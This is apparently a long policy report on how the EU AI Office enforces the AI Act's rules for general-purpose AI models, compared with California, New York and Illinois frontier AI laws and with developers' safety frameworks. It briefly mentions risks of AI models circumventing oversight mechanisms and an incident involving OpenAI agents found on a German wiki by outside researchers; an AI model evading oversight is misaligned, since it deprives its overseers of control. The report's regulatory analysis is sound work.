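| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with independent experts if needed | The company's information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
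| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. It can fine a company for ignoring a request without testing its model, and the Office can investigate a systemic risk without first finding the company's documents inadequate.

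Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55. If officials conclude from the documents alone that a company tested its model too lightly, they apparently can't use Article 93 to order better tests. They would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or pursue a fine for breaching Article 55.

Before it uses any of the first three powers, the Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers new safeguards during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them.

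Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all violations, including withholding information or access: 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph puts the maximum for withholding at 1% or €7.5 million, figures that resemble those for AI systems, which come under a different article. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the difference in the maximum fine is €2 billion.

### The procedural rules

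Two weeks before enforcement began, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for evaluations and fines. Under these rules, the Commission can ask for much deeper access than a customer has, including a model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing.

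In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can see the Commission's file only at this stage, and normally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted documents. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

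The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. A company therefore has reason to ask whether a meeting with officials is an informal compliance dialogue or a structured dialogue under the Act.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which acts as the EU representative of GPAI providers, so he has probably seen at least one of the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday.

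Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, and asked about:

- protection of models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- independent external evaluations;
- monitoring of models after release.

The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

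The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the Office. The Office asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Some of these companies may have had a valid reason for not publishing a summary, since developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

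Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. He infers from the requests that the Office expected every provider by then to have checked whether its models meet the criteria for GPAI and systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

The full list of questions doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether all providers received the same basic questions. The deadlines for answering don't appear to be public either, although Article 91 requires every request to set one.

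*More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report, adds that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' cybersecurity risks. It is unclear whether either company was among the 30 or more, but they would fit better in the safety group because they were already in contact with the Office.

### Does "simple" mean voluntary?

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request". The Digital Omnibus uses the term this way for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If the Office sends a simple request about one of these systems, it must tell the company that answering is voluntary, though the company can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. To compel an answer, the Office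 must adopt a formal decision.

However, this distinction applies to AI systems, and Article 91 does not make it for models. Under Article 91, the provider or its representative "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. An Article 91 request is therefore binding whatever its title. The request must state its legal basis, so a recipient can check which rules apply.

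The word "simple" in the title could still mislead a company lawyer who knows the rules for AI systems. Article 91 requires the request to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for giving no answer, so the lawyer might conclude that the company could ignore the letter. That mistake might help the company argue for a lower fine, but it would be a poor reason not to answer. The Office could prevent the confusion by dropping "simple" from the title.

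### What a request demands of the company

Suppose Alder's developer receives a request from the Office on Monday 10 January 2028, asking how well the model could attack software before its release. The developer has 21 days to answer. Under the procedural rules, that period starts on the next working day and ends on 31 January.

WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for requests, how to escalate them, and how to review answers for legal issues and accuracy. One person on the legal team should receive each request, send its questions to the right teams and be the only person who replies to the Office. Otherwise, the product team and the safety team might give officials different answers. The same person should stop the deletion of relevant records and decide early whether the company needs more time. The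 Commission can extend the deadline if the company asks before it expires and gives good reasons.

The evidence will be spread across the company. The safety team has the test results, engineers have the logs, and the purchasing department may have the external evaluators' contracts. The authorised representative has a copy of the technical documentation, which should match the one at headquarters.

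The engineers who ran the tests should then check the draft. A lawyer might write that Alder solved 30% of the hacking tasks, its score in the first test, but an engineer would know that it solved 65% with better tools and more attempts. Without the second figure, the answer would be accurate but misleading, and the Commission could fine the company for it.

The lawyers also have to decide which documents they can withhold as privileged legal advice. Article 91 doesn't mention privilege. In competition cases, the EU courts have protected advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's in-house lawyers. If the Commission takes the same approach, a memo from the general counsel about weaknesses in Alder's safeguards may not be privileged.

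A company can't refuse to answer because the answer would reveal trade secrets, but it should mark them clearly. Once the Commission opens proceedings, it can require the company to identify its confidential information and justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

Someone with legal authority to represent the company must approve the answer. Outside lawyers can submit it, but the company remains fully responsible for any mistakes. The executive who approves it should get a list showing the source of each factual statement and who checked it.

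The procedural rules appear to cover answers to requests as well as documents in fine proceedings. They require a qualified electronic signature, the EU's strictest kind of digital signature, which an executive in California may not have. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if it can't open the file or verify the signature. The company would therefore be safer filing several days before 31 January.

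### Better records and more careful wording

A request can expose poor records. If the safety team needs ten days to work out which version of Alder it tested in July, the company has a strong reason to start recording version numbers automatically. The next request and the next incident investigation will then take less work. Companies can get much of this benefit by answering a practice request before a real one arrives.

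Requests may also make staff more careful about what they write. The Commission can ask for any information necessary to assess compliance, which could include an evaluator's notes or emails. Suppose an evaluator writes, "I think Alder could take down a hospital network, and we haven't tested this properly." If the company releases the model anyway, that sentence could help the Commission show that the company was negligent. A cautious lawyer might tell evaluators to write "further testing may be beneficial" instead, or to raise concerns by phone.

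The executive who decides on the release would then get a weaker warning. The company's records might look tidier, but its risk management would be worse. A company can reduce this danger by barring its lawyers from rewriting the evaluators' conclusions, as in the split arrangement described earlier. The Office can help by treating a record of honest disagreement as a sign that the company's process works.

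The wording of Article 101 gives companies more reason to be cautious. The Commission may fine a company that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and the article doesn't clearly limit this to answers to formal requests, so it might also cover a Model Report or a statement in an informal dialogue. If companies read it this way, they may send lawyers to meetings where officials would learn more from engineers.

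### The Office's capacity

The Office needs people who can use these powers. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small and the pool of independent experts who can evaluate those models as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of GPAI models by 2030. The unit's current headcount does not appear to be public.

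The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but it sets no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process. It also adds to the Office's work, which now includes supervising many AI systems as well as models.

The European Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to help the Office with work that includes model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel can also alert the Office to a systemic risk and ask it to request information from a company. The panel held its first meeting only shortly before enforcement began.

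The Commission can hire experts for evaluations through public calls or procurement, or appoint members of the panel directly. It isn't publicly clear how many experts it has under contract. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but a strict test of independence would probably leave fewer qualified candidates, as it would for the evaluators whom companies hire.

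The Office also gets information from outsiders. People who work with providers can use its whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel. If a report from such a company leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems, so a member of the public can use it to report a chatbot but apparently not the model behind it.

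### Can the Office verify what companies claim?

The Office has a good chance of catching a false claim about what a model can do. If a company reported that its safeguards block 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, officials could get the version that customers use, switch off the company's logging, and try a few thousand requests of their own. If 30% got through, the company would have to explain the discrepancy. The Office can also compare the Model Report with external evaluators' reports and with complaints from companies that use the model. Even a few evaluations a year could make other companies more careful, because they wouldn't know which model the Office would test next.

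It is much harder for the Office to check what happened inside a company. Testing Alder can't show whether the head of research overruled the evaluators, or whether the safety team got the computing time it asked for. The Office would need internal records, but the company selects and sends those, and an official can't ask for a document without knowing or guessing that it exists.

Inspections would help, but the Office's inspection powers are clearer for AI systems than for models. Under the Digital Omnibus, its officials can enter the EU premises of a company whose AI systems they supervise, copy records and question staff. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models. The Office might use an inspection of a chatbot to learn about the model behind it, but a company could object that this goes beyond the inspection's purpose. Many of the relevant people and records are also in the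 United States, where the Office can't inspect premises on its own authority.

The incidents of 2026 support this more pessimistic view. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint may be too harsh, since Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before it disclosed its role. But in both accounts, the Office relied on a company for the information. Outside researchers, not officials, discovered the OpenAI agents on the German wiki.

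The AI Office can probably now verify a few important claims about a model if it concentrates on them. It relies on companies' own accounts for most other claims, especially those about how they made their decisions. Whistleblowers are its best chance of learning about a document that a company would prefer not to send.

### The record by December 2026

The August requests are the only formal use of these powers against model providers that is clearly public. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also distinguishes asking for information from publishing enforcement findings.

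As of early December, the Commission didn't appear to have announced any evaluation, required measure, formal proceedings or fine under the Act's rules for GPAI models. It may have sent more requests or started an evaluation without announcing it. The reported inquiries into OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents don't show that it had opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

Four months is too short to conclude that the Office is unwilling to act. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission has already used that law on an AI product. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of X over xAI's chatbot Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the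 platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Commission has also pursued a company outside AI over poor answers to its requests. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the online retailer Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its EU activities, IT systems and business records, and may have obstructed an investigation. An AI developer's incomplete answer to one of the August requests could therefore lead to the first case, even if the developer's model is safe.

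## Do developers build one compliance programme for Europe or one for every jurisdiction?

California also regulates the large American developers that answer to the AI Office, and New York and Illinois soon will too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing each new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

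New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In December 2026, California's law is therefore the only one of the three in force.

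### How the laws compare

| | EU (Act and Code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model at about 10^26 FLOP or more | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 FLOP | Large frontier developers |
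| Framework | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No general audit, but external evaluators test models | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| What the company publishes | Summary of training content; safety summaries where the public needs them | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework, reports on new models and material from the audits |
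| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalties, which the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations |

The California thresholds and deadlines come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The New York terms come from the amendment's text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties in New York, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about each model.

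The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the state laws a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Both views have some merit, because the three frameworks cover many of the same topics but set different incident deadlines, and only Illinois requires an audit.

The gap between the states and the EU is wider. A company whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties in Europe and none under New York's law. The kind of obligation differs too. New York requires a large developer to write a framework describing in detail how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and internal use. The state can fine the developer if it doesn't follow that framework. But unlike the Code, the law doesn't forbid a company from releasing a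 model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A developer could apparently comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

The American rules on internal use are clearer than the European ones. New York requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. This applies even if the developer never plans to sell the model. A developer that keeps a powerful research model in-house may therefore have a firmer duty to tell New York about its risks than to tell the Commission.

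### Two designs

A developer could run a single programme that follows the strictest rule on every point. It would apply the programme to every model above 10^25 FLOP, meet the shortest deadline for reporting incidents, hire an auditor every year and publish its framework for all its markets. Alternatively, it could run one set of evaluations, one incident register and one security programme, and have its lawyers use the results to write the separate documents each jurisdiction requires.

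A single programme is easier for staff to follow, because an engineer who finds a problem doesn't need to know which law applies. But companies can't always identify the strictest rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The AI Office receives more detail than California's reports give the public, so a single text that satisfied both would reveal material that would help attackers. A company therefore needs a confidential Model Report and a public version. In both California and New York, a system card can serve as the public version if it contains the required information.

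New York can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which is another reason to separate the documents. Suppose a company promises in a single worldwide framework to test how persuasive each of its models is, because the Code covers harmful manipulation. If it skips the test for one model, it would have to answer to the AI Office and possibly to New York's Attorney General. The company could argue that the promise was never part of its New York framework, since New York's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, but it wouldn't need that argument if it had a separate New York document that left the promise out.

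Separate documents, however, can become inconsistent. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a Model Report rates a model's cyber risk as "moderate" and the public report in New York rates it as "low", the company should be able to show that the difference comes from the two laws' definitions. One person should approve the risk conclusions in all the documents, even if different lawyers write them.

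Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the annual audit in Illinois as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. A company with separate documents for each jurisdiction could ask the auditor to check only the Illinois one. Including the European framework would probably cost little more, because the auditor will have to look at the same test records and release decisions anyway, and it would give the company some of the outside assurance that most developers don't disclose today.

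### One incident under three sets of deadlines

In the earlier invented example, Alder's developer had to report the theft of the model's weights to the AI Office by 13 October 2027. Here, the example also assumes that Alder and its developer are large enough for the state laws to apply. New York counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Pozza, Scott and White report that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, so the example uses New York's definition for both states. On that basis, the company does not yet have to report the theft to either state.

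At 10:00 on Friday 12 November, the company learns that a gang has used the stolen copy to attack a hospital in Lyon. Several patients are badly hurt, and others are still in danger.

| Deadline in November 2027 | Jurisdiction | What the company must file |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 13, 10:00 | California and New York | Emergency notice, because patients are still in danger |
| Sunday 14 | EU | Initial report, if the disruption of the hospital is serious and irreversible |
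| Monday 15, 10:00 | New York | Incident report |
| Saturday 27 | California | Incident report |
| Saturday 27 | EU | Initial report on the harm to patients, if no earlier EU deadline applied |

The EU dates are based on the assumption that the attack counts as a new incident, but the AI Office might accept the news as an update to the October report. The hospital's location in France probably doesn't matter under New York's law, which covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state and doesn't require the injury to happen there.

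Under the single programme, the company would tell all three authorities about the theft in October and about the hospital by Saturday morning. It could choose a deadline without first deciding whether the disruption was irreversible, but it would sometimes send the states reports they hadn't asked for.

With separate documents, the company could choose not to report the theft to the states in October, but someone would have to remember it. The lawyer who correctly decided that no state report was due may have closed the file. When the news from Lyon arrives five weeks later, the company has 24 hours to reopen the file and find an appropriate authority. Under New York's law, that may be a police or public safety agency rather than the office that receives the 72-hour report.

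Reporting an incident to Brussels doesn't replace reporting it to New York, because New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The state can accept only federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. New York requires a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, while the Code requires the chain of events and the company's response. It makes sense for developers to work to the shortest deadline for every incident and file a separate report with each authority.

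### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. The framework covers how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, the tiers it uses, its safeguards, the protection of model weights and its response to incidents. Because Anthropic publishes it as its framework under SB 53, the company is legally accountable for these practices. In Anthropic's view, the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning such commitments.

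Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) remains voluntary. In it, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, maintain a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Anthropic says it will use separate documents wherever legal requirements go beyond the policy or differ from it.

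Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced its legal framework, it didn't identify who approves it, which is odd because the framework is more binding than the RSP. If the framework also serves as Anthropic's framework under the Code, the AI Office should know who approves it, because the Code requires signatories to describe how they approve changes.

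The legal framework probably covers Europe too, since Anthropic has described it as assessing all four of the Code's compulsory risks. Blockchain.News, a weaker source, reports that Anthropic uses the framework for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. However, the December announcement doesn't mention the EU or list harmful manipulation among the risks. Anthropic may have added manipulation to the framework later or simply left it out of the announcement.

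### OpenAI's combined document

OpenAI comes closest to using a single document. Its Frontier Governance Framework is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code. In it, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks, and treats the Model Report as the equivalent of California's transparency report. But OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, so it has also separated what the law requires from what it chooses to do.

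Even the combined document has some separate provisions for California and the EU. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, while the Irish company is responsible in the EU. The six-monthly review of Model Reports applies only to models covered by the EU Act. But the Irish company's board sees all material changes, even those that matter only in California, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

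A combined document can also end up following the narrower of two rules. OpenAI's process covers internal models only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York's law uses almost the same phrase, but as one example of the risks from internal use that a framework must address. OpenAI's published scope therefore looks too narrow for New York as well. The company has until 1 January to change it.

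Neither company appears to have built a separate safety programme for Europe. Doing so would make little sense, since they sell largely the same models everywhere and a test of a model's biology capabilities gives the same result in any jurisdiction. They do separate their compliance documents by jurisdiction, especially the commitments they make.

### Should legal and voluntary promises be separate?

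The first reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from legally required frameworks is that it lets a developer aim for things it may not achieve without risking penalties. In its RSP, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on security and wants to log all critical AI development work so that AI can search the logs for signs of trouble. If these plans were in a New York framework and failed, the company could face a fine of $1 million, and up to $3 million the next time, so its lawyers would sensibly advise it to promise less.

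A developer's voluntary policy can also cover risks that the law leaves out. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research deals partly with rapid shifts in the global balance of power, which may not involve any single incident. A binding threshold can also discourage a developer from declaring that a model has reached it. According to GovAI, one justification for rewriting Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was that the old version gave the company a reason not to make such a declaration, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Fines would give developers a stronger reason not to declare it.

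The objection is that companies will commit to as little as possible in the binding document and keep their strongest promises in the one they can rewrite. There is evidence for the second claim. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause two months after it published the legal framework. In July 2026, it also reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It had a reasonable argument about confidentiality, and it disclosed the change. But staff who can read the whole report are one of the few checks on what the company leaves out of the public version, and no regulator had to approve the reduction.

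It is harder to show that the frameworks companies write to comply with the law are shrinking, because they are new. The danger that they will shrink is probably greatest in US states, where a company largely writes the standard it must meet. The Code sets a higher minimum for the legal document because it prohibits releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company that separates its promises by jurisdiction, as well as separating binding promises from voluntary ones, could keep that rule in its European document and leave it out of its American ones.

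Anthropic could weaken the objection by moving a voluntary promise into its legal framework after keeping that promise for a year or two. The outside review of its procedures would be a good candidate, because Illinois will soon require something similar.

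## Have developers managed risk differently since the obligations began to apply?

Developers have published fuller safety frameworks since August 2025. Examples of companies delaying a release or adding a test because of the EU's rules are much harder to find.

### What would count as a change

Alder's developer could have a new framework, a risk officer and a complete Model Report and still train, test and release models much as it did in 2024. The table separates evidence of better risk management from evidence of better documents only.

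| Part of the work | Better risk management | Only new documents |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | The company delays or restricts a model because it failed the company's criteria | A Model Report justifies a decision the company had already made |
| Evaluations | A new test finds an ability that earlier tests missed | The company describes its old tests in the Code's terms |
| Security | Fewer employees can copy the weights | The company sets a Security Goal that its old protections already met |
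| Escalation | A warning reaches an executive in hours instead of days | The company writes an escalation procedure that nobody uses |

Even a fact in the middle column wouldn't show that the EU caused the change. Since August 2025, models have become more capable, California's law has taken effect, and several serious incidents have become public. Any of these could make a company more careful. The best evidence of the EU's influence would be an internal record or an employee's account that linked a decision to a specific duty.

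### Practice at the start

Many companies had safety policies before they had legal duties. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Four more did so later, and twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, is the nearest thing to a baseline for those policies. It is an imperfect one because it came out in December 2025, after the obligations began to apply. The researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

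The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best framework on each criterion.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Where the best score was high but the median was low, good precedents existed but few companies followed them. This was clearest in governance, where Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer but the median company scored zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies had little to copy in areas where even the best score was low. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks.

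Like these policies, the Code outlines capability levels and the safeguards needed at each level. It may therefore change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had such policies in 2023 and already do much of what the Code calls for. It could change much more at a company starting from 8%, but the weakest companies may not have a model with systemic risk, in which case Article 55 doesn't apply to them.

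This argument is weaker where no company had a good precedent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". That seems right for acceptance criteria, which the Code requires companies to define in advance and make measurable. Acceptance criteria are therefore a good place to look for any changes the Code has caused at the leading developers.

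The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. A legal duty could therefore make the most difference to security, but the change may be slow. The European Commission accepted in 2025 that signatories might need time to carry out the Code's cybersecurity measures. Outsiders can see little of this work because describing defences in detail would help thieves.

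### How the frameworks changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the most detailed before-and-after evidence. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and coded 710 commitments as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new. Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

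Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed, but these accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. For about half of those, they mentioned the general type of commitment that had changed. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

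One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research previously referred to progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

However, the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, new and stronger commitments make up about half of all the changes. A simple count can't show whether the new commitments matter more than the weakening of many old ones, because it counts a broken promise to pause the same as a new promise to publish a summary.

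Zhu didn't compare revisions before and after the EU's duties began, but the study's counts make this possible.

| Date of the new version | Revisions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 3 | 78 | 12 | 32 |
| After 2 August 2025 | 9 | 152 | 65 | 141 |

The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them fell from 87% to 70%. An effective law might produce this drop, but the evidence is weak. Almost all of the earlier changes come from two revisions, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. California's law may also explain part of the improvement. Meta added 57 new commitments, more than any other company, even though it refused to sign the Code. The Code's promises therefore can't explain Meta's additions, though the Act may have influenced them because Article 55 also binds Meta.

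Legal duties don't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Zhu compared the revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when California began to require a justification for material changes. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of revisions before that date and 67% after it, although there were too few revisions to call this a real increase. A company could satisfy the Code's changelog requirement with a line saying it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive". Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

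These results should be treated with some caution. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, including on Anthropic's own frameworks, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. The study also mainly covers voluntary policies, which may differ from the legal frameworks. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its portal, so outsiders can't check its changelog against them. The AI Office could make this comparison for every signatory, because it receives each update.

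### What independent ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on the Index's four-point scale.

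The grades below, from the Future of Life Institute's summary, cover the three areas closest to the Code.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | D- | D | F |
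| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Whether a developer signed the code is a poor predictor of these grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing, xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing the safety chapter, and Mistral signed the whole code and came last. The comparison may be unfair to Mistral, which might have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

Small changes in score between editions are weak evidence that a company manages risk differently. The reviewers choose their own weights, and the mix of companies and evidence changes. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies answered the survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. A company can therefore gain points by disclosing a practice it has had for years.

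The reviewers' complaints about how companies make decisions are more useful than the grades. They found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a risk threshold to a decision about deployment. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. They also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, many employees start using a model. All three companies have promised to follow the Code's safety chapter.

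The Index found that five developers, including these three, had published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. It concluded that the documents had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The deadlines thus seem to have affected what companies wrote, but the Index gives much less evidence that they affected who could block a release.

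### The use of external evaluators

External testing is a better sign of change, because an outsider has to do the testing and may find a problem. The AI Frontiers article in favour of the Code counts the external testing requirement among the Code's main improvements on earlier practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the Code as an emerging reason for companies to use external evaluators more consistently. It also points out that evaluators who want access to a company's next model have a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one.

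The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

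The episode shows that a request from the US government can affect who tests a model and when, even after a company has promised the EU that it will use outside evaluators. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, which lets a company choose its evaluators. AISI's director also wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic may not have placed the model on the EU market by then.

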